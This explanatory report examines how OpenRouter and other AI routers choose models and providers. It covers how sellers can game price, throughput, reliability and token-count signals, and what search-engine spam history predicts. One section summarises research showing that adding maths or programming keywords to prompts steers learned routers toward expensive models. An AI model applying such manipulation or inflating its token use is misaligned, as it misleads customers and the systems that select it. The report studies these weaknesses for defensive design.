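# How competition to be selected by routers and aggregators reshapes the behaviour of AI models and their providers

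## What routers and aggregators choose, and why being chosen matters

A router is a system that decides, for each request, which AI model answers or which company runs the model. An aggregator is a service that offers models from many companies through one interface and one bill, usually with a router inside. The best-known aggregator is OpenRouter, founded in 2023 and owned since November 2026 by the payments company Stripe. A customer connects its software to OpenRouter once and can then switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of code.

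An aggregator relies on developers, which train models, and providers, which run models on their own machines and sell the answers. Anthropic does both for its Claude models, while Meta trained the Llama models and let other companies run them. An endpoint is one provider's running copy of one model, with its own price, speed and settings.

### From request to answer

Suppose a company wants a summary of the latest changes to its software. Its program sends the text to OpenRouter, along with a key that identifies the account and usually the name of a model. The router first discards endpoints that don't meet the customer's conditions, such as a price ceiling or a ban on providers that keep data. It picks one of the rest, forwards the text and passes the answer back as the provider generates it. If that provider fails or is at capacity, the router tries another. OpenRouter bills the customer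 only for the run that succeeds, so a provider that the router passes over earns nothing from the request, however good its answer would have been.

Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. They quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with one price for input tokens and another, usually higher, for output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, a 3,000-token request with a 500-token answer costs 0.4 cents. A wordier model that uses 2,000 tokens for the same answer costs 0.7 cents at the same listed prices. The effective price is what the user pays for the finished answer, given the tokens used and any discount for text the provider has already cached. A provider with lower listed prices can therefore have a higher effective price.

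### Two decisions, two contests

OpenRouter's guide to routing separates two independent decisions: which model answers, and which provider serves that model.

The company's Auto Router makes the first choice, in which developers compete with each other to have their models picked. A customer that cannot predict what its users will ask can leave the model unspecified, and software from another company, Not Diamond, picks one for each prompt from a curated pool. The customer can choose a setting from 0 to 10, where 0 always selects the most capable model and 10 the cheapest. The default is 7. A request to sort a list of names might then go to a small model and a difficult programming error to a large one.

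The second decision matters most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and sell its answers. A closed model is available only from its developer and companies the developer licenses.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 providers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The most expensive provider charged 6.1 times as much as the cheapest, and scores on multi-step maths ranged from 40% to 75%. The maths test was short enough for chance to spread the scores, so the true gap is probably narrower than 35 points. But with 150 questions per test, the team still found one endpoint for this model that was close to normal on general knowledge and badly degraded on multi-step reasoning. Across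 the larger tests, more expensive providers were consistently faster, but price had no stable relation to accuracy.

Copies of the same model differ partly because of quantization, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes worse. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes up 35, so the provider needs far less hardware. OpenRouter's technical documentation, *Provider Routing*, warns that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. OpenRouter lets customers filter endpoints by precision, but one of the options is "unknown". Even endpoints with the same precision label can differ sharply in accuracy, as He and colleagues found. Providers also differ in the software they run and in how they group and time out requests.

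Choosing a poor provider can undo the benefit of choosing the right model. He and colleagues simulated a router that sent easy questions to a model with 8 billion weights and hard ones to a model with 70 billion, then used the cheapest provider of whichever model it had picked. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 55.9% of the questions went to endpoints that scored more than five points below the best provider of the same model, and on HumanEval, a programming test, 57.5% did. The cheapest provider was good enough on a set of school maths problems, so the damage depended on the task.

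### Who or what does the choosing

Provider marketplaces list competing endpoints and divide the traffic among them by formula. OpenRouter's formula weighs measured price, speed and reliability, among other things. Some companies prefer to run the routing themselves, and Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) gives LiteLLM as an example of the software they use.

A learned router is a model trained to predict which model will do best on a given prompt. RouteLLM, a simple research example, chooses between one strong, expensive model and one weak, cheap one. It was trained largely on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two answers and pick the better. For each prompt, it estimates the probability that the strong model would win, and calls that model only when the probability passes a threshold set by the operator. *Dynamic Model Routing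 and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes this from cascading, in which a cheap model answers first and the system moves up to a stronger one only if the answer looks inadequate. For sellers, this means that selection depends on how models did on earlier prompts under a router like RouteLLM, and on the answer just given in a cascade.

Public leaderboards leave the choice to people. Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an economic study, describes the ranking by tokens used that OpenRouter publishes. These choices change slowly. A programmer who looks up the leading model in March and builds it into a product may not check again until the following year.

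AI agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, also choose. When an agent needs a flight price or a database search, it typically reads short descriptions of the available tools, or of other agents that offer the service, and calls one. The seller usually writes the description, so the selection signal, meaning anything the chooser measures or receives and uses to choose, can be little more than an advertisement.

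### The money that follows the choice

OpenRouter (2026) reported in August 2026 that it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million programmers and companies, and that its volume had grown at least tenfold every year since its founding. At an illustrative average price of 50 cents per million tokens, that traffic would be worth $5 million a day. A change to the selection rule that moved 1% of that traffic would then shift about $18 million a year from some sellers to others.

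Stripe agreed that month to buy OpenRouter, whose customers include NVIDIA and Zoom, and announced on November 10 that the purchase had closed (Stripe, 2026). Neither company disclosed the price, but press reports cited in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* range from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion only a few months earlier, according to *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (Albergotti, 2026). One explanation for such a price, from the research firm Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*, is that a company in the middle influences which providers get the work. OpenRouter promised at the time of the sale to stay neutral among models and providers.

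Other companies are building routers too. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, built one for its own use and has opened it to everyone, with free routing until the end of 2026. Ramp says the router handles over 2.75 trillion tokens a month and has cut its own model costs by 30%. Cursor has put a router inside its coding assistant and reports savings of roughly 30% to 50% for early customers. Meta is working on Switchboard, a rival to OpenRouter, and may use it to lower its own AI costs, according to a report in The Information. The savings are the companies' own figures, but where they are real, most of the money comes out of the revenue of whichever developer or provider used to get the work.

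In the Axios article *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, Mills (2026) concludes that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities and could threaten the leading developers' margins. In August the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open. OpenAI and Google each had one model in the top ten, and Anthropic had none. Average token costs had also fallen since mid-May, which Mills attributes to the leading developers cutting prices to win back customers.

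By contrast, *State of AI* (2026), a January study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that even drastic differences in cost did not fully shift demand. Closed models kept the high-value work at high prices, while open models took the high-volume, cheaper work. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking by tokens counts a trivial request and a valuable one equally if they are the same length. Open models can therefore fill the top of the ranking while closed models still collect much of the money. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service built for switching, so they are a poor guide to companies that buy directly from one developer.

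Models are predicted to become interchangeable for the hardest work, but they aren't yet. Providers of the same open-weight model are much closer to being interchangeable, because they all sell the same weights under the same name. They can compete only on price, speed and whatever the buyer cannot easily see.

The wider market has also become more competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Over three years, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. That is roughly the change from two equal firms to five.

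### Improvement, gaming and Goodhart's law

Much of this pressure benefits users. Under OpenRouter's current rule, a faster provider can charge more than its rivals and still receive the request. A provider that installs faster chips raises its measured speed and shortens its users' wait.

Gaming means improving a selection signal without improving the value to the user that the signal stands for. For example, a provider could switch Llama 3.3 70B from 16 bits to 4, cut its price by a third and climb to the top of a list sorted by price. The model would be listed under the same name, but it might begin to fail on customers' harder problems. Part of this has been observed. OpenRouter acknowledges that some providers serve more heavily quantized variants that perform worse than the same model hosted elsewhere, and that customers have no quality score to sort by. Customers can only exclude a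 provider or restrict the precision.

The motive for quantizing a model is harder to establish. A company that uses the model to sort support tickets may lose nothing at 4 bits and benefit from the lower price, but the same endpoint misleads a customer who took the model's name as a guarantee of how well it reasons. Quantization becomes gaming only when the seller gains traffic from a low price that buyers take to be the price of the full-quality model.

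Users can also manipulate routers, for instance by wording an easy prompt to look hard so that it goes to an expensive model, but the focus here is on sellers.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

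As long as little of a router's traffic depends on price, a low price is fair evidence that a provider is efficient. Once traffic follows price, every provider has a reason to look for the cheapest way to lower it. Suppose better scheduling software would cut a provider's costs by 10% after six months of work, while coarser quantization would cut them by 30% tomorrow. A router that selects only on price rewards the quantization more, and sooner. A provider that refuses to use coarser quantization loses traffic to one that does, even if neither intends to deceive anyone.

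How unreliable a measure becomes depends on how easily sellers can improve their score without delivering anything, and on whether anyone checks. Speed is harder to fake than a tool's description, because a provider generally has to send fast answers to at least some users, while a tool's seller can rewrite the description for free.

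## List the selection signals and work out what each one rewards

A designer can find most of a selection rule's weak points on paper by listing every selection signal, noting who supplies each number, and working out the easiest way for a seller to improve it. Sometimes the easiest way also helps the user. When it doesn't, the rule needs another signal or a check. OpenRouter is a good example because it publishes much of its rule for choosing among providers and has changed that rule several times since October 2025.

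### A rule that rewarded low listed prices

OpenRouter's earlier default routing depended on little besides price. The router moved any provider with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue. It then picked at random among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If three healthy providers charged $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, their weights would be 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The $1 provider would therefore get about 73% of first attempts, the $2 provider 18% and the $3 provider 8%.

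Because traffic is allocated by the inverse square of price, a small provider that halves its price gets roughly four times the traffic and twice the revenue. If p is its price and c its cost of serving a million tokens, its profit is proportional to (p − c)/p², which is highest when p = 2c. The maximum profit is then proportional to 1/c. A provider that cuts its costs by 30% and lowers its price by the same percentage roughly doubles its traffic and earns 43% more. The gain is the same whatever the source of the saving, including coarser quantization.

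Sellers of open-weight models change their prices often. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 changes in listed prices on OpenRouter between 22 August and 19 November 2026, 97% of them on open-weight models. The median change was 21%, and a cut of that size would raise a provider's weight by 60% under the inverse-square rule. The data do not include reasons for the changes, so competition for routed traffic is only one possible explanation.

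The old rule also did not account for how many tokens a provider used. Suppose two providers are equal except that one lists a 20% lower price per token and emits 30% more tokens for the same answers. Its weight is 1/0.8², or 1.56, compared with 1 for the other provider, so it gets 61% of the traffic. Yet when output makes up nearly the whole bill, its answers cost 4% more (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that OpenRouter occasionally saw a provider use 30% more tokens than the median on the same benchmark tasks. Padding, a model stuck in a loop or a quirk in the provider's software could each explain the excess. In March 2026, OpenRouter raised such cases with providers but didn't use them in routing decisions.

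### From hand-picked endpoints to Auto Exacto

Weighting by price also did not account for whether the answer worked. Failures are easiest to see in tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to trigger actions in the customer's software, such as a database search. One missing bracket can stop the software from running the call.

In October 2025 OpenRouter introduced Exacto, a set of hand-picked endpoints for five open-weight models. To qualify, a provider had to be among the most accurate at tool calls, call tools about as often as its peers, and not appear too often on customers' lists of providers to ignore (Clark, 2025, *Provider Variance*).

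The second criterion stops a provider from improving its score on the first, accuracy, by making fewer calls in difficult cases. A rival could manipulate the third by opening accounts and putting a competitor on their ignore lists, although there is no evidence that anyone has. Clark wrote that OpenRouter didn't believe any of its providers had ever intentionally compromised quality. OpenRouter depends on those providers for its business, but it also sees how they handle its traffic.

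Customers had to ask for Exacto by adding a suffix to the model's name. Its provider lists stayed fixed until staff repeated the analysis, so a listed provider could let its quality slip in the meantime without losing its place.

Auto Exacto, launched in March 2026, automated the process and applied it by default to requests that include tools. About every five minutes it rechecked each provider's throughput (the tokens it produces per second), the share of its tool calls that were well formed, and its scores on two benchmarks. It then sorted providers into three tiers:

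- **Verified good:** there is enough data, and nothing abnormal in any of the signals.
- **Insufficient data:** the provider hasn't yet handled enough requests to judge.
- **Deranked:** the provider is a statistical outlier on at least one signal.

The router tried the tiers in that order. Within each tier it kept the existing order, which depended mainly on price.

OpenRouter's *Provider Integration*, a guide for sellers, lists the original cut-offs. A provider dropped to the bottom tier if it fell more than 1 standard deviation below the median on benchmarks, 1.5 on throughput or 2 on tool-call success. OpenRouter applied no cut-off for models with fewer than four providers.

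Oliva reported that the tool-call error rate fell by 88% for the model GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7, from around 8% to nearer 1%. For gpt-oss-120b it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%, and for DeepSeek V3.2 by 16%. These results come from live traffic but cover only about two days. A router that avoids endpoints with many malformed calls is also almost certain to reduce malformed calls. DeepSeek V3.2's score on a simulated airline service desk rose from 69% to 74%, which is a better sign, though that benchmark was itself one of the routing signals.

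### The default in November 2026

By November 2026 OpenRouter had replaced the inverse-square default as well. It now compares what a good response would cost at each provider, using six inputs measured from recent traffic: effective price, throughput, time to first token (the wait before an answer starts to appear), rate limits (how often a provider refuses requests because it is full), reliability, and the share of tool calls that are well formed.

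The router picks a provider at random for each request, with the odds weighted heavily toward those nearest the top. Providers far behind still get a small share of traffic so that the router can detect any improvement. A provider with far more errors or refusals than its peers gets no traffic until it recovers. OpenRouter's routing guide lists the inputs but not their weights, so a provider can tell whether each one raises or lowers its share, but not by how much.

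The table adds listed price, which still determines the order when customers choose to sort by price. The behaviour in the third column is predicted from the rules, not observed.

| Signal | Honest improvement | Cheapest improvement | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed price | Run the model more efficiently | Quantize coarsely, or list a low price and use more tokens | Worse or dearer answers |
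| Effective price | Reuse cached text, waste fewer tokens | Cut the model's reasoning short | Worse answers to hard questions |
| Throughput | Install faster chips | Lengthen the answers | A longer wait and a bigger bill |
| Time to first token | Keep spare capacity | Start answers early and finish them slowly | No earlier finish |
| Rate limits | Add capacity | Queue requests instead of refusing them | A longer wait |
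| Reliability | Fix faults | Return an empty answer marked as a success | No answer |
| Well-formed tool calls | Repair the software that formats calls | Force every call into valid form, right or wrong | Tidy mistakes |

Throughput rewards longer answers. According to OpenRouter's guide for sellers, it is the number of output tokens divided by the total time taken, including the wait before the first token. Suppose a provider takes one second to start and then produces 100 tokens per second. A 500-token answer takes six seconds, so the measured throughput is 83 tokens per second. If the provider pads the answer to 650 tokens, the user waits 7.5 seconds, but the measured throughput rises to 87 tokens per second.

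*So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes responses to an AI assistant that used 345 tokens and carried a success code but contained no answer. The most likely cause is a software fault. The guide for sellers counts a response as a failure if it has an error code or lists an error as its reason for stopping. These responses had neither, so a rule that checks only for those errors would count them as successes.

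An overloaded provider can improve two of the inputs, rate limits and time to first token, together only by adding capacity. If it refuses requests, it does worse on rate limits, and if it queues them, it does worse on time to first token. Before refusals counted, OpenRouter advised busy providers to refuse requests early, because refusals didn't affect uptime while queueing lowered throughput. A provider that refused too often could end up with too little data for the top tier, but otherwise it lost little beyond the request itself. A designer can look for other pairs of signals where the easy way to improve one makes the other worse.

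Auto Exacto still reorders the providers for requests that include tools. Other requests follow the default unless the customer asks for something else. OpenRouter's guide to Auto Exacto does not specify how the reordering combines with the default's random shares, so a provider cannot tell whether it would lose all or only most of its tool-calling traffic if it were deranked. Customers opt out of Auto Exacto by sorting on price, which also switches off the new default, so providers again compete for their requests on listed price alone.

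The two mechanisms also conflict. The default keeps a conversation with one provider while that provider still has the earlier text cached, but Auto Exacto may move the conversation to another provider partway through. The new provider then has to process the earlier text again at full price.

The default's reach has grown. On 16 November, Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues announced in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026) that Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, was replacing its own router with OpenRouter's. OpenRouter measured a 46% fall in capacity errors and a 16.9% fall in the wait for the first token under the new routing, as quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026). The router selects for both improvements, so they don't show whether the answers got better.

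### What effective price fixes and what it misses

A provider's effective price can be far below its listed price. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that one provider of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash listed input at 16.5 cents per million tokens but effectively charged 1.46 cents, because 93% of the input came from its cache at a steep discount. If another provider had the same price list but served only half the input from its cache, its effective price would be nearly six times as high. A router that compares listed prices would treat the two providers as equal.

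Using effective price would also correct the traffic split in the earlier example of the wordy provider, whose answers cost 4% more than its rival's. If the router applied the inverse-square formula to the cost of an answer, that provider would get 48% of the traffic instead of 61%.

The correction works only if the router compares the cost of whole answers. OpenRouter says its effective price reflects a provider's cache use and typical mix of input and output tokens, but that could also describe an average price per token. A request with 1,000 input tokens at $1 per million and 500 output tokens at $2 per million costs 0.2 cents, or an average of $1.33 per million tokens. If a second provider charges the same prices but pads its answer to 650 output tokens, the answer costs 15% more while the average price per token rises by only 4.5%, so comparing averages would hide most of the padding.

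The requests must also be comparable. Oliva points out that one provider may serve mostly users of a particular coding tool while another handles very different requests. Their average bills would then differ even if both providers behaved identically.

A provider can also overstate the token count without changing the answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider might report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer then pays twice as much for the same word. The provider's profit is the revenue from the reported tokens minus the cost of generating the real ones and finding the false split. Under a fixed price per token, overreporting is therefore profitable whenever the extra revenue exceeds the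 cost of finding the false split.

Requiring providers to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token would expose strange ways of splitting text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is then computationally hard, but a provider doesn't need the longest one. In tests with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, a shortcut found longer splits that looked plausible and brought in more than they cost to find. These were laboratory tests, not evidence that any provider does this.

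Their remedy is to charge by the character. The text fixes the number of characters, so how the provider reports splitting it into tokens can't change the bill. They prove that if an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, only charging in proportion to the number of characters removes the incentive to misreport. Providers could still earn more by padding answers, because padding adds characters.

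A router that compares the cost of whole answers is partly protected from false token counts even if it doesn't detect them, because an inflated count raises the bill just as a price rise would, and traffic moves to rivals. This does little where a closed model has only one seller. If the router uses the provider's own count to calculate throughput, reporting twice as many tokens also doubles the provider's apparent speed.

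A router can recount the tokens in an answer, but not those in hidden reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and many sellers charge for that text without showing it. *CoIn* (2025) reports that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes providers that overstate the count from those that add worthless text to the reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating the hidden count from the prompt and the answer. According to *Token Inflation* (2026), however, audits of token counts remain unreliable while the provider controls the evidence.

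Effective price also gives providers the opposite incentive, to make the model think too little. Customers can usually set how much effort a reasoning model should make. Moustafa sent one prompt to more than 20 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash at low, high and maximum effort, three times each. Most providers respected the setting, but DigitalOcean, GMI Cloud, Mancer and Venice were exceptions. Three calls per setting are too few to establish why. A provider that always kept the reasoning short would have a lower effective price and finish sooner. On a question that needs no tools, none of the default's six inputs would reflect a worse answer.

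### Pass marks and continuous scores

Auto Exacto uses thresholds to sort providers into tiers. Oliva says OpenRouter chose tiers over a single blended score because they are easier to understand and debug, though it might try a blend later. The November default scores providers on a mostly continuous scale, with a cut-off for those that fail far more often than their peers.

A pass mark gives providers no extra reward for scoring above it. Suppose the mark on a benchmark is 60%, a provider scores 75%, and price decides the order among those that pass. The provider can quantize its model until it scores 62% and use the saving to undercut its rivals. A provider at 58% has a strong reason to find two more points, whether by repairing its software or by tuning it to the benchmark's questions, while one at 40% may not try.

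With a continuous score, every extra point brings some traffic. The leader has a reason to keep improving, but every provider also has a reason to game the score, and random variation in the measurements shifts traffic too. The weights determine how much of one signal makes up for another. Suppose one point of accuracy brings as much traffic as a 2% price cut. A provider that can gain the point for 1% of its price will improve its accuracy, and one that would have to spend 3% will cut its price instead. If tuning to the benchmark costs almost nothing, both will do that first. The designer of a continuous score therefore needs to know what a point is worth to users, whereas the designer of a pass mark only has to decide what is unacceptable.

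The original Auto Exacto rule compared each provider with the current median, so if every provider had quantized its model at the same time, the median would have fallen and no provider would have failed. OpenRouter now sets the passing mark for benchmarks at two standard deviations below the median from roughly the first 21 days of testing a model and keeps it there, so a shared decline would show up.

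But Oliva also observed that providers differ most just after a model's launch, while they are still fixing their software. If the standard deviation comes from the same early scores, a messy launch leaves the pass mark too low even after scores improve. For example, an early median of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points would put the mark at 60%. If providers later settled at around 76%, each could drop 15 points and still pass. Raising the mark once scores settle, and never lowering it, would close most of that gap.

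### What a learned router responds to

A learned router has no published list of the signals it uses, so listing them starts with its training data. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested RouteLLM routers trained on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 120,000 artificial examples judged by GPT-4. This training rewarded answers that the site's visitors and GPT-4 preferred, which are not always the correct ones.

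The version that Kassem and colleagues used most gives each pairing of a model M and a prompt q a score, δ(M, q). It estimates the strong model's chance of winning as

P(strong wins) = σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)),

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. After training, only the prompt changes from one request to the next. A developer that improves its model gains no traffic until someone retrains the router, and one that makes its model cheaper and worse loses none.

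Kassem and colleagues then tested which features of a prompt affected the router's choice. They collected simple tasks that a weak model could do as well as a strong one, such as sorting three numbers in a programming language. The router sent all of the simple programming and arithmetic prompts to GPT-4o, the strong model, along with 99.8% of a set of easy programming problems. It sent most writing prompts to the weak model. It appeared to route prompts by subject rather than difficulty. Adding mathematical or programming keywords to writing, science and role-play prompts that had gone to the weak model switched an average of 98% of them to the strong one.

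Two commercial routers from Amazon did better on some of these tests. One, which chose between two Claude models, sent the stronger model 30% of the simple programming prompts and 7% of the easy programming problems, but still 64% of the simple arithmetic. The models in these tests are now old, and some test sets had only 50 prompts. Newer routers may estimate difficulty better, and running the same tests on them would show whether they do.

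A router that relies on a request's subject can give one developer a whole category of work. Suppose 70 out of 100 programming requests are easy enough for a cheap model. A good router would send the strong model only the other 30, while one that relies on the subject would send it all 100, more than tripling the revenue of the strong model's developer. The developer could gain this advantage by winning votes on programming prompts before the router is trained. It could also exploit keywords if it controlled software that writes prompts, such as a coding assistant that adds a standard introduction to every request. The sensitivity to keywords has been found in the laboratory, but it is a forecast that developers will use it to win traffic.

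OpenRouter's Auto Router used to predict the best model for each prompt. Since August 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*, a small classifier has assigned each prompt to one of about 30 types of task. The router then ranks models within the customer's chosen cost tier by their share of OpenRouter customers' spending on that type of task over the past seven days. In OpenRouter's tests at the default setting, the new router scored 85.2% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 86.6% for the old one, at 36% of the cost. On a research benchmark, it scored 63% compared with 43%, but cost nearly twice as much.

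This router reacts to new models within days, which a router with fixed training data cannot do. But spending is price multiplied by tokens. If two models in the same tier have the same prices and handle the same number of requests, the one that uses 30% more tokens attracts 30% more spending and ranks higher. OpenRouter's choice of model can reward wordiness, which its choice of provider is supposed to penalise, unless customers notice the larger bills and leave.

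## Use the history of search engines to predict manipulation

Listing a rule's signals shows which tactics could benefit sellers. The history of web search shows what sellers do once they find such tactics, because website owners have competed for higher search rankings since the 1990s and researchers have recorded much of what they tried. It also shows which countermeasures worked, and for how long.

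The basic reference is *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005), which the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compiled with help from experts at a major search company. It defines spam as any deliberate action meant to make a page look more relevant or important than its true value justifies. Some of the techniques it describes boost a page's rank, and others hide the boosting.

### Keyword stuffing and link farms

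Early search engines judged relevance largely by counting words. The standard score, TFIDF, multiplies a term's share of the words on a page by a measure of how rare the term is across the collection. Suppose "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of the collection's 40 pages. The page's score for "apple" is 6/30 × 40/4, or 2. An author can raise the score to 3.3 by adding the word six more times, without telling the reader anything new.

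This is called keyword stuffing. Some spammers went further and put whole dictionaries into their pages to match rare queries. Others inserted search terms into copied news articles, so that filters for plain repetition missed them.

Site owners could also describe a page in its meta tags, which browsers don't display. Spammers abused these so heavily that search engines eventually gave the tags little or no weight. A router that relies on sellers' descriptions of their own tools is open to the same abuse.

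Links from other sites were harder to fake. PageRank, the algorithm that made Google's name, gives a page a high score if important pages link to it. The score of a page p is

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N,

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small score just for existing.

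Spammers exploited that term with link farms. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe the best design, in which the spammer's n pages all link to one target page, the target links back to each of them, and no links lead out of the farm. The target's score is then (1 + αn)/(1 − α²) times the minimum, or about 3,067 times with 1,000 pages. Farms were once too expensive for most spammers, but cheap domain names and hosting made them common.

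Spammers also collected links from sites they didn't own. They posted links in blog comments and bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. They also built "honey pots", sites that attracted links by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, and that contained hidden links to a spam page.

### How TrustRank answered link farms

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) observed in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that good sites seldom link to bad ones. They therefore changed PageRank so that only a small set of good sites, which an expert has checked by hand, gets a starting score. Trust then spreads from those sites along links, as scores do in PageRank, and weakens with distance.

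Under this rule the 1,000 pages of a link farm start with no trust, so adding more of them doesn't help. The farm gets trust only through links from outside, such as one in a comment on a respectable blog. The links inside the farm can still multiply that trust by up to about 3.6 when α is 0.85.

The team tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They reviewed 1,250 candidates by hand and kept 178. Each had a clearly identifiable organisation behind it, such as a university or a company, which made it less likely to deteriorate. One of the researchers then classified a separate sample of sites, and 135 of the 748 usable ones were spam.

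PageRank had let a good deal of spam through. The team ranked sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total scores. The second group contained 665 sites, among the most important on the web, and almost 20% of those sampled from it were spam. When the team ranked the sites by TrustRank instead and kept the group sizes the same, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

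TrustRank's drawback was that it gave a score of zero to every site that nobody linked to, good or bad. There were more than 13 million of these sites. A router that trusts only providers with a long record would treat an honest newcomer the same way.

### Cloaking

A page stuffed with keywords is unpleasant to read, so spammers had a reason to show it only to the search engine. In cloaking, a site's server sends one page to the engine's crawler (the program that collects pages for the index) and a different page to everyone else. The server recognises the crawler by its internet address or the name it gives when requesting a page. Redirection has a similar effect. The crawler indexes one page, but a script on that page immediately sends visitors to another. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* treats cloaking as the main way of hiding spam pages and notes that few researchers had addressed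 it.

Some sites have an honest reason to treat crawlers differently: they remove menus and advertisements from the crawler's copy to help the engine index the content. It is therefore hard to tell from the difference alone whether a site intends to deceive. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that the crawler should identify itself as an ordinary browser. A router's test prompts similarly need to look like ordinary users' prompts, because a provider that recognises them can answer them with a better model.

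### J.C. Penney, Panda and Penguin

In February 2011 David Segal reported in The New York Times that the department store J.C. Penney had for months ranked at or near the top of Google's results for searches as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A specialist the newspaper consulted found about 2,000 pages with links to Penney's site, many on sites unrelated to clothes or furniture. Someone had evidently paid for the links. Penney denied authorising them and dismissed its search consultants.

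Google lowered Penney's rankings by hand, and the store's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 52 on 10 February. Google acted only after a journalist had investigated the manipulation and Penney had spent the Christmas season at the top of the results. Penney did sell dresses, so many searchers probably got what they wanted, and the main victims were competing shops.

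Content farms were a different problem because they broke few rules. Demand Media, the best known, used search data to work out which questions people asked and what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answers. It then paid freelancers small sums to produce thousands of articles and videos a day. The pages matched the queries but often contained little useful information.

Google responded in February 2011 with a change later known as Panda, which it said noticeably affected 11.8% of US queries. Its engineers had asked outside raters whether they would give a site their credit card number, or trust its medical advice for their children. They then built a classifier to separate the sites that people trusted from the rest. Poor pages in one part of a site could now lower the ranking of the whole site, so publishers who added thin pages put their good ones at risk.

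Penguin followed in April 2012 and penalised sites for keyword stuffing and for link schemes like Penney's. Because bad links could now lower a site's rank, a rival could buy them and point them at a competitor. Google soon gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to discount most bad links instead of demoting the site. A router that penalises providers for appearing on customers' ignore lists runs the same risk of sabotage by rivals.

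### Search quality after two decades of countermeasures

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" for about a year, until September 2023. It collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. Many of the pages carried affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys the product.

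Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages nearer the top had more of these links and more repetitive text. These are averages over millions of results and can't identify an individual spam page. They also don't show that the engines reward affiliate links themselves, because sites that earn commissions have more money to spend on raising their rank.

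For comparison, the team ran the same searches on ChatNoir, an academic search engine with a simple word-matching formula. ChatNoir returned spam and affiliate pages much less often, even though it is easy to manipulate, probably partly because nobody earns money from ranking high on it. It also searches a fixed collection of popular pages, which may account for some of the difference.

Google's updates reduced spam, but Bevendorff and colleagues found that the benefit was temporary. By the end of the year Google showed somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, while text quality had declined on all three engines, according to a passage of the study quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2024). In March 2024 Google announced new rules against mass-produced pages and the abuse of expired domains, a tactic Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had described 19 years earlier.

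### Why ranking by relevance can backfire

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, which puts the page most likely to be relevant first. Under fairly mild conditions, this serves users best if the pages are fixed. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) examines what happens when authors change their pages in response to the ranking.

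For simplicity, the model assumes that users read only the first result, the engine identifies relevant pages without error, and publishers know how often people search for each topic. It also assumes that a publisher gains exactly as much as its reader does. Publishers therefore gain nothing by deceiving readers, so any harm the model predicts arises without spam.

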